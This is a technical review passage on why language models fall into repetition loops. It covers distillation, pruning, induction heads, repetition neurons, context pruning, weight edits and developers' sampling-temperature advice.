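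### Distilled models that loop more than their teachers

Many small reasoning models learn from long solutions written by a larger model, a process called distillation. Pipis and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, with 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of answers at temperature 0 that repeated some 30-token passage, for two thresholds: at least 20 occurrences and at least 60.

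| Model | At least 20 times | At least 60 times |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 49% | 41% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 37% | 22% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 54% | 41% |
| OpenThinker-3 1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker-3 7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of OpenThinker-3 | 4% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

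In each model family with more than one size, the smaller models looped more. Size doesn't explain all of the difference, because the two models with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned from different teacher models, looped in 76% and 30% of answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, made little difference in the only pair that allows a comparison, Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The plus version is Phi-4-reasoning with a small amount of reinforcement learning added.

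OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher looped in 4%. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

Raising the temperature reduced looping in every model and largely eliminated it at the highest temperatures tested, but even there the students' answers were longer than the teacher's. The same differences between students and teachers, and between small and large models, appeared on a set of graduate-level science questions.

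Most models looped more on hard problems than on easy ones. OpenThinker-3 1.5B had a loop rate of 51% on the 20 problems it found hardest and 13% on the 20 it found easiest, judged by its accuracy at temperature 0.8. Hard problems also tend to need longer answers, which give a loop more chances to start. The two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often solved a problem and then kept repeating sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text", and they reached that stage more often on easy problems.

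The Qwen and Phi-4 models trained only to follow instructions looped very little, unlike the reasoning models from the same families. Duan and colleagues found repeated statements much more common in reasoning models than in base or instruction-tuned ones, though repeated numbers were equally common in all three. Pipis and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learn to restate and backtrack from the solutions in their training data, and that these habits give loops more chances to start.

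To compare student and teacher on identical text, they cut off the letter-pairing answer just before its final loop and had each model continue it. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's five did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for a useful insight into the problem. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

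The result changed when the text already contained a lot of looping. In the answer about divisibility by 22, the student had repeated one argument several times before it got stuck repeating a line of sums. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations from that point also got stuck, so a better-trained model can still get stuck when a loop is already under way.

### How a hard step can lead to a loop

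Pipis and colleagues describe one way imperfect learning can cause loops. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. The correct step is equally likely to be any of n steps, and the student can't tell which one is correct in a given case. They prove that the standard loss then leads the student to give the easy step probability p and each of the n steps only (1 − p)/n.

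With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 0.7. Each of the five hard steps is correct in a fifth of cases, so the student gives each a probability of 0.7 / 5, or 0.14. The easy step keeps its probability of 0.3 because it is the same in every case. Under greedy decoding, the teacher makes progress but the student takes the easy step. If that step leads back to the same decision, the student takes it again. Lowering the temperature has a similar but milder effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the student's probability of taking the easy step rises from 0.3 to 0.48.

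The researchers tested this idea on a task in which every step is known. A model must walk through a small map from a start to a goal, and the prompt lists all the map's connections. The start leads to a hub, and five separate paths lead out of the hub, but only one reaches the goal. Only the choice at the hub is hard, because the model has to work out which path ends at the goal. In the training walks, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

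A transformer with about 85 million parameters behaved much as the calculation predicts. Under greedy decoding, many of its walks went back and forth between the start and the hub. The model reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. With paths of two steps instead of four, the model learned which path to choose at the hub and did not loop under greedy decoding.

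Smaller networks looped even on short paths. On a slightly harder version of that task, a network with 12 layers never returned from the hub to the start under greedy decoding, while one with two layers did so about 10 times per walk and one with a single layer about 53 times. The single-layer network also gave the jump back to the start an average probability of 0.53 per walk, above the 0.3 in its training data. So in very small networks, the easy step can gain probability while the hard steps lose it.

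Random sampling breaks these loops but doesn't teach the model which path is correct. In a variant with some exploration, the training walks took the correct path on half of their visits to the hub and a wrong one on a fifth. At temperature 1, the trained model's walks averaged 67.4 tokens, 2.74 times the 24.6 that a perfect learner would average. If a model can't distinguish the paths, it takes the correct one on 14% of visits to the hub, compared with 50% for a perfect learner. Sampling at temperature 1 doesn't change these probabilities, so the model needs many more attempts.

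Pipis and colleagues presented this work at ICML 2026. They later retrained the models for these map tasks because filler tokens in the training sequences had interfered with the first version. Retraining changed some details but not the main conclusions, and it didn't affect the results for real reasoning models.

### Equal choices and repeated mistakes

Loops also appeared in a version of the map task where the choice at the hub was not hard to learn. The training walks took one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if that path was wrong. The model learned to give each path a probability close to 0.2, with small errors. But on successive visits to the hub, the top-ranked path was the same 80% of the time, and the second-ranked path was the same 60% of the time.

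Under greedy decoding, the walks therefore kept returning to the same path. On average, a walk visited its most-visited path 11.84 times, and only 44% of walks reached the goal. Self-reinforcement doesn't fully explain this, because the second-ranked path also kept its rank even though greedy decoding never takes it. At every positive temperature tested, about 99% of walks reached the goal, and at temperature 1 they were about as long as the training walks. Using a positive temperature works well as a remedy when the learned probabilities are nearly right.

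Even if a model had learned the probabilities perfectly, the five paths at the hub would be tied, and greedy decoding with a fixed rule for breaking ties would choose the same one every time. It is therefore misleading to blame these loops mainly on errors in learning. The training walks did not favor untried paths, so the model could not learn to favor them from that data. When the researchers lowered the probability of each visited path by 0.1 in the training data, greedy decoding always reached the goal and never repeated a path. Distilled models might benefit from training on solutions that try something new whenever they return to an earlier decision.

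Hard choices can also make a model repeat a particular mistake. In a version with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. At first the student can't tell the paths apart. Once it has tried a wrong path, the text shows that this path is one of the four, so the student's best estimate for it is 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. The wrong path now has the highest probability, so greedy decoding takes it again. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the heavy looping in that version, where accuracy rose from 15% under greedy decoding to 80% at temperature 1. This kind of looping resembles the repeated argument about divisibility by 22.

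In the first map task, a small amount of repetitive training data made loops self-reinforcing. With ordinary training, the probability of returning to the start stayed roughly level or fell as a loop continued. When one training walk in a thousand only went back and forth between the start and the hub, this probability rose towards 1 during a loop. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns per walk rose from 6 to 34. Loops already occurred without these examples, which mostly made them harder to leave. In the version with equal choices, a similar rise required one example in a hundred, and the effect on accuracy was small.

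These small tasks show that each mechanism can produce loops, but not how much each contributes in a real reasoning model. Nobody can list all the possible next steps in a real solution or measure the probability of each.

### Different models trained on the same text

If the training text determined how much a model repeats, models trained on the same text should repeat to a similar degree. Vera Zúñiga tested this on 17 existing models. Each run starts from two random tokens with no prompt. At each step, the model's most probable next token replaces the older of the two. The main measure is the share of 96 runs that end with one token repeating forever.

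The Pythia and GPT-Neo models are all transformers trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Between 37% and 80% of Pythia runs ended this way, depending on the model's size, compared with at most 5% of GPT-Neo runs. The difference held between models of nearly equal size, with 43% for Pythia-160M and 5% for GPT-Neo-125M.

The Pythia and GPT-Neo models both often reached a line break. In the two larger GPT-Neo models, 54% and 59% of runs ended on one, a higher share than in most of the Pythia models. After a line break, the Pythia models predicted another one, but the GPT-Neo models almost always predicted something else. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text may determine which tokens a model tends to reach, while something else in the trained network determines whether it keeps repeating them.

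However, the census is a poor guide to ordinary loops. With a two-token memory, every greedy run must eventually enter a cycle, as the finite-state argument showed, so GPT-Neo's low score means only that its cycles contain more than one token. In an earlier study by Vera Zúñiga, the share of runs ending on one repeated token fell to zero in four of six models once they could read 16 tokens, and adding a nine-token prompt greatly changed the results. The comparison is also observational, and the model families differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and data order, any of which might explain the contrast.

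Pythia-410M was also trained on a version of the Pile with most duplicate documents removed, and comparing the two models comes closer to an experiment on data. The share of runs ending on one repeated token was 46% for the original model and 43% for the deduplicated one. But the deduplicated model went through its smaller dataset almost one and a half times, which brought back some of the duplication. Removing duplicate documents also does little about words that repeat within a document, which is the kind of repetition Li and colleagues hid from their models.

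The census is consistent with the training experiments. The experiments show that changing the repetition a model learns from can greatly change how much it repeats, and the census suggests that repetition can also differ between models for other reasons.

### Loops after pruning

Pruning, which removes part of a trained network to make it smaller and faster, can increase looping even without more repetitive training data. Developers then train the pruned model further to restore its abilities. Lee and colleagues pruned a Llama model in two ways, trained it further on Alpaca, and counted how many continuations of Wikipedia text were mostly repetition.

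| Model | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6% | 5.9% |
| Parts of each layer removed | 63.1% | 12.4% |
| Whole layers removed | 63.7% | 15.4% |

The additional training is unlikely to be the cause, since training on Alpaca greatly reduced repetition in Li and colleagues' Llama 2 model. Lee and colleagues think that a pruned network can no longer represent several good continuations at once. Near the start of a loop, the original model often gives similar probabilities to a few reasonable tokens. If the pruned model puts most of the probability on one of them, it has fewer ways out of the loop.

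They propose two additions to the training that follows pruning. FOCUS trains the pruned model to match the original model's probabilities, with extra weight on the tokens that the original model considers very likely or very unlikely. RePAIR works with pairs of continuations. The pruned model writes a text that falls into repetition, the researchers cut it off just before the first repeat, and the original model writes a new continuation from there. The loss for each pair is

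max(0, m + good − bad)

where "good" and "bad" are the average values of −log p per token for the new continuation and the repetitive one, and m is a fixed margin. The loss falls to zero once the good continuation is more probable than the bad one by that margin.

The next table gives results for a pruned Llama 3.1 8B with nucleus sampling. All the models in the table learned from the original model's probabilities. An output counts as repetitive if a repeated sequence makes up at least 30% of it.

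| Training after pruning | Repetitive outputs | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 7.3% | 21.69 |
| With unlikelihood training | 5.4% | 21.67 |
| With DITTO | 5.3% | 22.07 |
| With RePAIR | 2.2% | 22.05 |
| FOCUS | 1.7% | 22.32 |
| FOCUS and RePAIR | 0.6% | 23.12 |

FOCUS also reduced self-reinforcement. When the researchers planted ten copies of a sentence, its probability rose more slowly in models trained with FOCUS than in those trained with ordinary distillation, and adding RePAIR slowed the rise further. The gain in overall quality is less clear, because a language model judge preferred FOCUS in 40.1% of comparisons and ordinary distillation in another 40.1%. The main tests used nucleus sampling, so they don't show how well either method works under greedy decoding, where pruning had done the most damage.

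### Training against the first repeat

Further training on worked solutions doesn't stop small reasoning models from looping, according to *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026), Liquid AI's introduction to one of its small models. The company's later method, Antidoom, changes the model's preferences only at the token where a loop begins.

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a training method for reducing repetition loops. The model first answers hard math and coding questions at low temperature, and a program looks for passages that repeat at least four times. The program marks the first token of the first repeat as rejected, then selects up to 20 likely alternatives from the model's own predictions at that position. Training raises the logits of these alternatives relative to that of the rejected token and keeps all other logits close to their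 original values. The most common first tokens were ordinary words. In one model, "the" started 11% of the loops, "So" 5%, and "Alternatively" and "Wait" 3% each. The developers limit how often each token is marked as rejected because suppressing common words too strongly harms reasoning.

In an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model, Antidoom reduced the share of looping answers from 10.2% to 1.4%. In Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding, the share fell from 22.9% to 1%. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes another developer's family of Arabic-centered models, reports that the method reduced the average loop rate from 13.8% to 1.2%.

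These results fit what Lee and colleagues found when they replaced two tokens at the start of each loop. Liquid AI stops training early, once the alternatives outrank the rejected token in 35% of examples, because longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Even a successful round can expose other tokens that start loops, so a second round sometimes helps.

Antidoom also changed which temperature worked best. Before Antidoom training, the LFM2.5 model scored better on benchmarks at higher temperatures, where it looped less. Afterwards, it scored best close to greedy decoding and did worse at temperature 1. For this model, the benefit of a higher temperature seems to have come from avoiding loops rather than from exploring more solutions.

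## Measurements and edits inside the network

To find out which parts of a network produce a loop, researchers record the activity of individual components while the model loops, then switch some of them off and generate the text again. Retraining and pruning, by contrast, change the whole network at once.

### How an induction head copies

A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a feed-forward network. The attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately through thousands of units called neurons. Each attention head and feed-forward network adds its output to a running set of numbers for that position, and the final set determines the logits.

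*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes two heads in different layers that together make the sequence A B ... A more likely to continue with B. In the sentence about the South Crater that Xu and colleagues' model kept repeating, heads like these would make "Crater" more likely to follow the second "South".

1. At the first "Crater", a head in an earlier layer has already copied in information about the token before it. That position now holds both "Crater" and the fact that "South" came before it.
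2. At the second "South", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, gives most of its attention to positions whose preceding token was "South". The first "Crater" is such a position.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position forward, which raises the logit of "Crater".

Once the sampler picks "Crater", the same steps raise "is", then "located", and so on through the sentence. The process needs two layers, so induction heads don't occur in one-layer models. They respond to earlier tokens that are similar enough to the current one, as well as to exact matches, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out.

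The loop is weaker at the end of the sentence, because many different words have followed a full stop. Suppose nine other sentences come before the looping one, and the head divides its attention equally among all the words that followed an earlier full stop. After one copy of the looping sentence, its first word gets a ninth of the attention. After eight copies, the repeats of that word together get half, and after 72 copies they get 90%. Real heads don't divide attention this evenly, but the example shows how copying can produce self-reinforcement. Copying by attention heads can't be the only cause, since recurrent networks without attention reinforce repetition too.

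*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory called "induction head toxicity", in which induction heads come to dominate the logits and outweigh the other heads, so nearly all the probability goes to repeating the text again. Attention patterns alone can't confirm this. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that switching a head off gives stronger evidence than observing where it attends. It adds that most heads can be removed without a catastrophic loss of performance, so a head may take part in a loop that would continue without it.

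### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for feed-forward neurons that become more active during loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They scored each neuron by taking its average activation over the first 30 tokens of the repetition and subtracting its average over the 30 tokens before. Only a few neurons scored high, most of them in the last layer and a smaller group in the middle layers. The highest-scoring neurons grew more active as the loop continued.

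Hiraoka and Inui then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero from the start of the repetition in 100 new texts. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. They conclude that these neurons are responsible for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. If other neurons can keep a loop going once the repetition neurons are off, 30% is an underestimate of what the repetition neurons normally contribute.

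In the reverse experiment, raising the neurons' activations partway through texts that did not loop made some of them loop, and raising more neurons made more texts loop. In a text about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then repeated sentences from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to promote copying in general rather than particular words. However, raising random neurons also made many texts loop, so the network may tend to loop whichever neurons are disturbed.

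A highly active neuron may also contribute little to the layer's output. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, measure the two separately in 23 models. With u for the neuron's own output and m for the output of the whole layer, both lists of numbers, its contribution is

(u · m) / (m · m)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the layer's output is (10, 0), a neuron that adds (2, 0) contributes 0.2. A neuron that adds (0, 3) is more active but contributes nothing, because other neurons cancel its effect. Patterns of contribution were more alike across model families than patterns of activation. Hiraoka and Inui's score uses activation alone, so some of their repetition neurons may respond to a loop without doing much to continue it.

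Single neurons often take part in several unrelated computations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the language model's activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) uses this method to find repetition features. Strengthening these features induces repetition, and switching them off reduces it. As with neurons, this shows that the features can promote loops but not what activates them.

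*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) finds that protein models also contain induction heads and repetition neurons, which help them complete repeated stretches of amino acids.

### Why removing more heads brings loops back

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested both kinds of component in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. To find induction heads, they repeated sequences of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the current one in earlier copies. They then switched heads off in 100 texts that looped under greedy decoding, starting from the point where the repetition began.

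Switching off the top 3% of induction heads (31 heads) sharply reduced the number of looping texts, but switching off more brought some of the repetition back. Doan and colleagues infer that only a small set of heads is responsible. That would explain why switching off more heads doesn't reduce repetition further, but not why it increases it.

Damage to the network is a more likely reason for the rebound, although the experiment doesn't test this directly. In a separate task, the model produced broken outputs as the researchers removed more heads. Pruned models also loop more than intact ones, as do models in which the activations of randomly chosen neurons are raised. A badly damaged network may be less able to produce new content but still able to copy. Removing random heads also reduced looping somewhat, so part of the initial improvement may not be specific to induction heads.

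Removing induction heads also harms a model's ability to learn from examples. Doan and colleagues gave the model ten labeled sequences and asked it to label another. For instance, "XHXH" follows a repeating pattern and "ZEWF" doesn't. Switching off the 31 heads lowered the share of patterned inputs that the model recognized by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task. Switching off 250 repetition neurons in the late layers lowered it by 38 to 68 points. Switching off 250 in the middle layers lowered it by at most 7 points and still reduced looping. In translation, switching off the late neurons lowered BLEU scores by 4 to 12 points, while switching off the middle ones lowered them by less than one point.

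The middle neurons are therefore the better target in practice. The result also shows that a model can lose some of its tendency to loop and still follow patterns in a prompt.

### Natural and prompted repetition

Researchers find many of these components by giving a model text that already repeats. The findings apply to natural loops, which the model falls into without a repetitive prompt, only if the same mechanism produces both kinds of repetition. *Repetitions are not all alike* tests this with pairs of prompts that lead to the same output. The researchers cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue them under greedy decoding. About 82% of the continuations became repetitive. For each of these natural loops, they made a second prompt containing only two copies of the repeated phrase, and the model continued it with the same phrase.

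In the natural loops, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycle. In the prompted loops, the probability started much lower and rose steeply around the second cycle.

The researchers also estimated whether each attention head's output favored the loop's next token or the strongest competing token. Two heads supported the loop in both conditions, but in natural loops they peaked only after about two cycles, when the text contained enough copies for the kind of copying seen in prompted loops to begin. Other heads were active mainly in one condition. In natural loops, many heads weakly supported the repetition, while in prompted loops most had little effect and a few opposed it.

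Nucleus sampling also affected prompted and natural loops differently. When the context already held several copies of the phrase, prompted loops usually kept repeating it even with a high p. Natural loops varied more and often switched to repeating something else.

These results suggest that a natural loop can start in one way and continue in another, which fits the distinction between entry and persistence. But origin isn't the only difference between the two prompts. Only the natural one has an ordinary sentence before the loop, and the researchers selected it because the model looped after it, which partly explains the high initial probability. The researchers didn't switch off any heads, so the differences between heads are correlational. In the smallest Pythia model, both kinds of repetition relied largely on the same two heads.

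*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* gives a related account in which natural repetition appears very early in training, before the copying circuit develops, and attention collapses onto low-information tokens such as line breaks. The survey also describes prompted repetition as highly confident, which matches Pythia's later cycles but not its first ones.

### Impasses and attention in reasoning models

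Duan and colleagues examined loops in long chains of reasoning, where meaning starts to repeat before wording does. They distinguish statement loops, which repeat sentences, from numerical loops, which repeat digits. A statement loop usually follows an impasse. The model writes that an approach has failed, then repeats the approach, starting many sentences with "But" or "Wait". Numerical loops tend to start in naturally repetitive calculations. For example, a long decimal expansion can fill the recent text with zeros, and the model then keeps writing zeros.

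Once the wording repeats, the network's internal state barely changes from one cycle to the next. Duan and colleagues compared the states at the same token in successive cycles and found that their similarity approached 1, the maximum. A simple classifier could distinguish looping states from normal ones with over 99% accuracy. Nearly identical text should produce nearly identical states, which makes these results less surprising.

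The researchers attribute the persistence of loops to a V-shaped pattern of attention, with most of the weight on the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones. This normally works well, since recent text is often the most relevant. In a loop, the recent text consists of copies, so the copies get more attention and make another copy more likely. The researchers observed this pattern but did not change it, so the increased attention could be a result of the loop as well as a cause.

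The repeated meaning that precedes a statement loop can serve as a warning. Duan and colleagues give each sentence a score x_i from a classifier that reads the network's internal state. They then keep a running total

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

where r is the average score in text that does not loop. If r is 1 and the scores are 3, 0, 0 and 0, the total goes to 2, 1, 0 and 0. If all four scores are 3, it reaches 8. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

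Across eight models, the alarm caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the wording began to repeat, with an average lead of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also went off in 24% to 34% of normal outputs. The test sets contained about as many looping outputs as normal ones, but if only one output in twenty looped, about seven of every eight alarms would be false. Stopping the model at each alarm would then interrupt many normal outputs.

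### Breaking a loop by pruning the context

*LoopGuard* changes what the attention heads can read without changing the model's weights. For every past token, the key-value cache stores a key, which later tokens match against, and a value, which they copy from. Removing an entry from the cache makes that token unavailable to later steps, although it stays in the visible output.

A loop keeps adding nearly identical entries to the cache. In many models, the attention score between two tokens depends on their content and the distance between them. If a text repeats every P tokens, the same content appears at the same distances P steps later, so the scores and the prediction hardly change.

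The method tracks three signals over the last 256 tokens: low token variety, high compressibility, and consecutive steps where the top token's probability exceeds 0.9. When at least two of these persist along with other signs of repetition, it removes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, along with a sparse sample of older text and some recent text from outside the loop.

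In tests with greedy decoding on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, the share of outputs that looped to the length limit fell from 93.5–100% without the method to 1.3–2.7% with it. The starting rates are high because the prompts were designed to induce loops, so the results don't show how often models loop in ordinary use. In half of the prompts, the model must extract data in a strict format from long, noisy news text. In the other half, it must draft, correct itself, expand and repeat, so some repetition is part of the task. The test set is called LoopBench but is unrelated to Duan and colleagues' set of the same name.

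Pruning stopped loops only when it was well timed. A version that pruned constantly still looped in 79.8% of outputs. The full method pruned 4.8 times per text on average, mostly between tokens 800 and 1,300, so pruning once was usually not enough. Another method, which keeps the tokens with the most attention, made looping slightly more common than no pruning on one half of the test set, probably because the looping tokens received the most attention.

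This is good evidence that copies in the context sustain these loops. It doesn't show that attention locking onto the copies is the decisive step, because any mechanism that relies on recent text would also lose its input. Accuracy did not fall on a separate set of questions about long documents. But the loop tests measure only repetition and length, so an output that no longer loops may still contain the wrong data.

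### Editing the weights of Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues edited the model weights directly. They used eight prompts that asked for lists, including the episodes of *Firefly* and *The Wire*, the 151 original Pokémon and the 88 constellations. Each of four Gemma 4 models answered every prompt with eight random seeds, both with thinking mode on and with it off. They sampled at temperature 0.7 with no repetition penalty and stopped each output at 1,536 tokens. The smallest model, E2B, had the worst result, looping in 7 of 8 constellation lists with thinking off. Thinking sometimes increased looping. The 31B model looped in 5 of 8 lists of *The Wire* episodes with thinking on and in none with it off.

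To choose what to edit, the researchers recorded one looping output per model. They switched off the attention or feed-forward part of each layer in turn to see how the probability of the loop's next token changed. They then estimated the effect of each neuron in the promising layers. With a for a neuron's activation and p for the probability of the loop token, the score is

−Σ a × (∂ log p / ∂a)

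summed over positions. It approximates how much log p would change if the neuron were off, so a negative score marks a neuron that supports the loop. Finally, they tried different edits and counted loops in complete outputs.

In the 26B model, most feed-forward computation takes place in blocks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The researchers therefore took a different approach with this model, looking for experts that the router selected much more often during a loop.

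For the held-out test, they kept the edits unchanged and used new seeds with six new prompts. Four were rewordings of the original prompts, and the other two asked for the US states and the chemical elements. They also tried five random edits per model that matched the chosen edit in size, type and layer.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 original outputs | Loops in 96 held-out outputs | Average with random edits, held-out |
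|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | Three neurons off | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | Three experts off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons off | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |

The chosen edit reduced the number of loops in 384 held-out outputs from 46 to 12. Random edits also reduced it, to about 33 on average, so more than a third of the drop did not depend on choosing the right components. The evidence is strongest for E4B and for the 31B model with thinking on, where the chosen edit beat all five random ones. In the 26B model, it did no better than the random edits. All the held-out loops occurred on the four reworded prompts, so the test provides little evidence about other tasks.

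In the paper, reversing the sign of a single neuron's output in E2B removed all 13 loops from the original outputs. On the held-out prompts, it stopped five loops but started three new ones, so the total only fell from six to four. The two-neuron edit did better on loops, but fewer outputs ended on their own (81 of 96, down from 90), and the lists contained fewer distinct items.

A similar edit to 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B reduced loops from 181 to 104 in 400 outputs. Antidoom, which trains against the first token of a loop, removed all 181, but 113 of those outputs still ran to the length limit. The same training produced no net improvement on Gemma's E4B.

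### Side effects and endless self-correction

Lazaridis and colleagues measured how much a repetition penalty damages code by asking E4B 30 times for a long Rust program. With a penalty of 1.30, 22 outputs ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented or invalid code. For instance, after using the real command "writeln!", the model switched to "writable!", which doesn't exist. A penalty of 1.15 caused no such damage, and the 31B model wrote valid code even at 1.30. The edited E4B model had no trouble with the task when there was no penalty.

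The weight edits had a different problem in the two larger models. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens on the three hardest prompts, many outputs stopped looping but never finished. The table shows the outcomes for 48 outputs from each version, with thinking on and no penalty.

| Model | Verbatim or soft loop | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
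| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The self-correcting outputs are examples of the doom looping described earlier, and they occur when the model can't recall a fact, such as an episode title. The loop detector misses most of them, so the number of detected loops fell even though fewer answers were finished. Adding a penalty of 1.15 to the edited models raised the number of finished answers to 32 for the 26B model and about 20 for the 31B model.

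The edit also disrupted some useful repetition. Before answering the constellation prompt, the original 31B model often checked its list by letter, ending with "W: (none), X: (none), Y: (none), Z: (none)". With a 4,000-token limit, it completed the list in 5 of 8 attempts. The edited model did this check in only 1 of 8 attempts and kept correcting itself in the other 7.

### What a successful edit proves

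If editing a component stops more loops than random edits of the same kind do, that component influences whether the model loops on those prompts. Recordings of activity can't establish this causal link. But the edit doesn't show that the loop starts in that component.

In the recorded output of E2B's constellation loop, the model gave the loop's next token a probability of 0.99997. Switching off the feed-forward part of layer 13 reduced this to 0.017, and switching off parts of layers 14 and 15 reduced it almost to zero, so these layers clearly produce the loop token. Yet editing neurons in layer 15 made looping worse, because the model settled on a different constellation. The edit that worked was to a neuron in layer 10, even though switching off that neuron changed the token's probability by less than 0.0001 at any one position. Lazaridis and colleagues think the neuron's small effects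 add up over hundreds of tokens.

Switching off a component also doesn't show how much it normally does if other components can replace it. When the researchers turned off the three strongest loop-promoting neurons in E2B's layer 10, four loops remained, on various constellation names. Reversing one neuron's output worked better, but it made the neuron push against the loop, which it never does in the original model. This kind of edit shows that a push in that direction can prevent the loop, but not that the neuron's normal output caused it.

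The top-ranked neurons mostly differed from one looping output to another, which is evidence against a single loop circuit. For two outputs from the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by about 10% in E4B and 20% in the 31B model. In the 31B model, switching off only the neurons that ranked high for both *Firefly* and *The Wire* left 9 to 11 loops in 64 outputs, while switching off the combined lists for the two prompts left none. The researchers use the rankings to find candidates for editing and don't claim to have found a general loop circuit.

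Activity can be an especially misleading guide to what causes a loop. In the 26B model, the three experts that were turned off had each handled under 6% of tokens before a recorded loop and over 60% during it. But turning them off worked no better on held-out prompts than turning off random experts. Their activity may have been a response to the repeated text.

The timing of an edit also affects what its results show. Hiraoka and Inui switched components off once a text had begun to repeat, as did Doan and colleagues, so both sets of results are about persistence. The Gemma edits apply from the first token and could affect both entry and persistence.

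None of these edits supplies a missing fact, which may be why the larger Gemma models went from repeating a title to endlessly correcting it. Lazaridis and colleagues consider missing knowledge a plausible cause but did not confirm it. A direct test would be to put the correct episode list in the prompt, without changing the weights, and see whether the loops disappear.

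## Loops in deployed systems and how people described them

Many people who run a language model can choose its temperature, and several developers of reasoning models warn them not to set it too low.

### What developers advise

DeepSeek recommends running its reasoning model R1 at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably 0.6, "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs." The lower limit is presumably meant to prevent loops and the upper limit incoherent text. DeepSeek says its website and app use a temperature of 0.6 for a later version of R1.

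Qwen's *Quickstart*, a guide to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, warns in capital letters against greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can cause endless repetition and worse performance. It gives no such warning for non-thinking mode, in which the model answers without a long chain of reasoning. Pipis and colleagues mention similar advice for QwQ-32B, although that model rarely looped in their tests.

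Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. Lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex math and reasoning. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* repeats the warning.

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.95 in DeepSeek's own tests | not given |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 |
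| Qwen3, non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.0 | not given | not given |

The developers who give this advice don't report how often loops occur or how much the recommended settings help, so the advice shows only that they take loops seriously. Google explains its recommendation by saying that it optimized Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature. This is compatible with the finding that a low temperature strengthens a model's preference for easy steps that make no progress, but Google doesn't describe the optimization.

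DeepSeek also reports endless repetition in R1-Zero, an earlier model that it trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Reasoning models can therefore loop even when they are not distilled.

The recommended settings should do more to prevent loops than to end them. Suppose a loop token has only one alternative and the software applies temperature before top-p. At temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, the sampler drops the alternative once the loop token's probability before temperature scaling reaches about 0.85. With Qwen's settings for non-thinking mode, the threshold is about 0.73.

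The Qwen team suggests a presence penalty between 0 and 2 to reduce repetition, and one of its examples for non-thinking mode uses 1.5. A penalty of 1.5 raises the threshold from 0.73 to about 0.92 if the rival has not yet appeared in the text. The team warns that a higher penalty may make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. The mixing makes sense because the penalty lowers the score of every word already used but not of its equivalent in another language.

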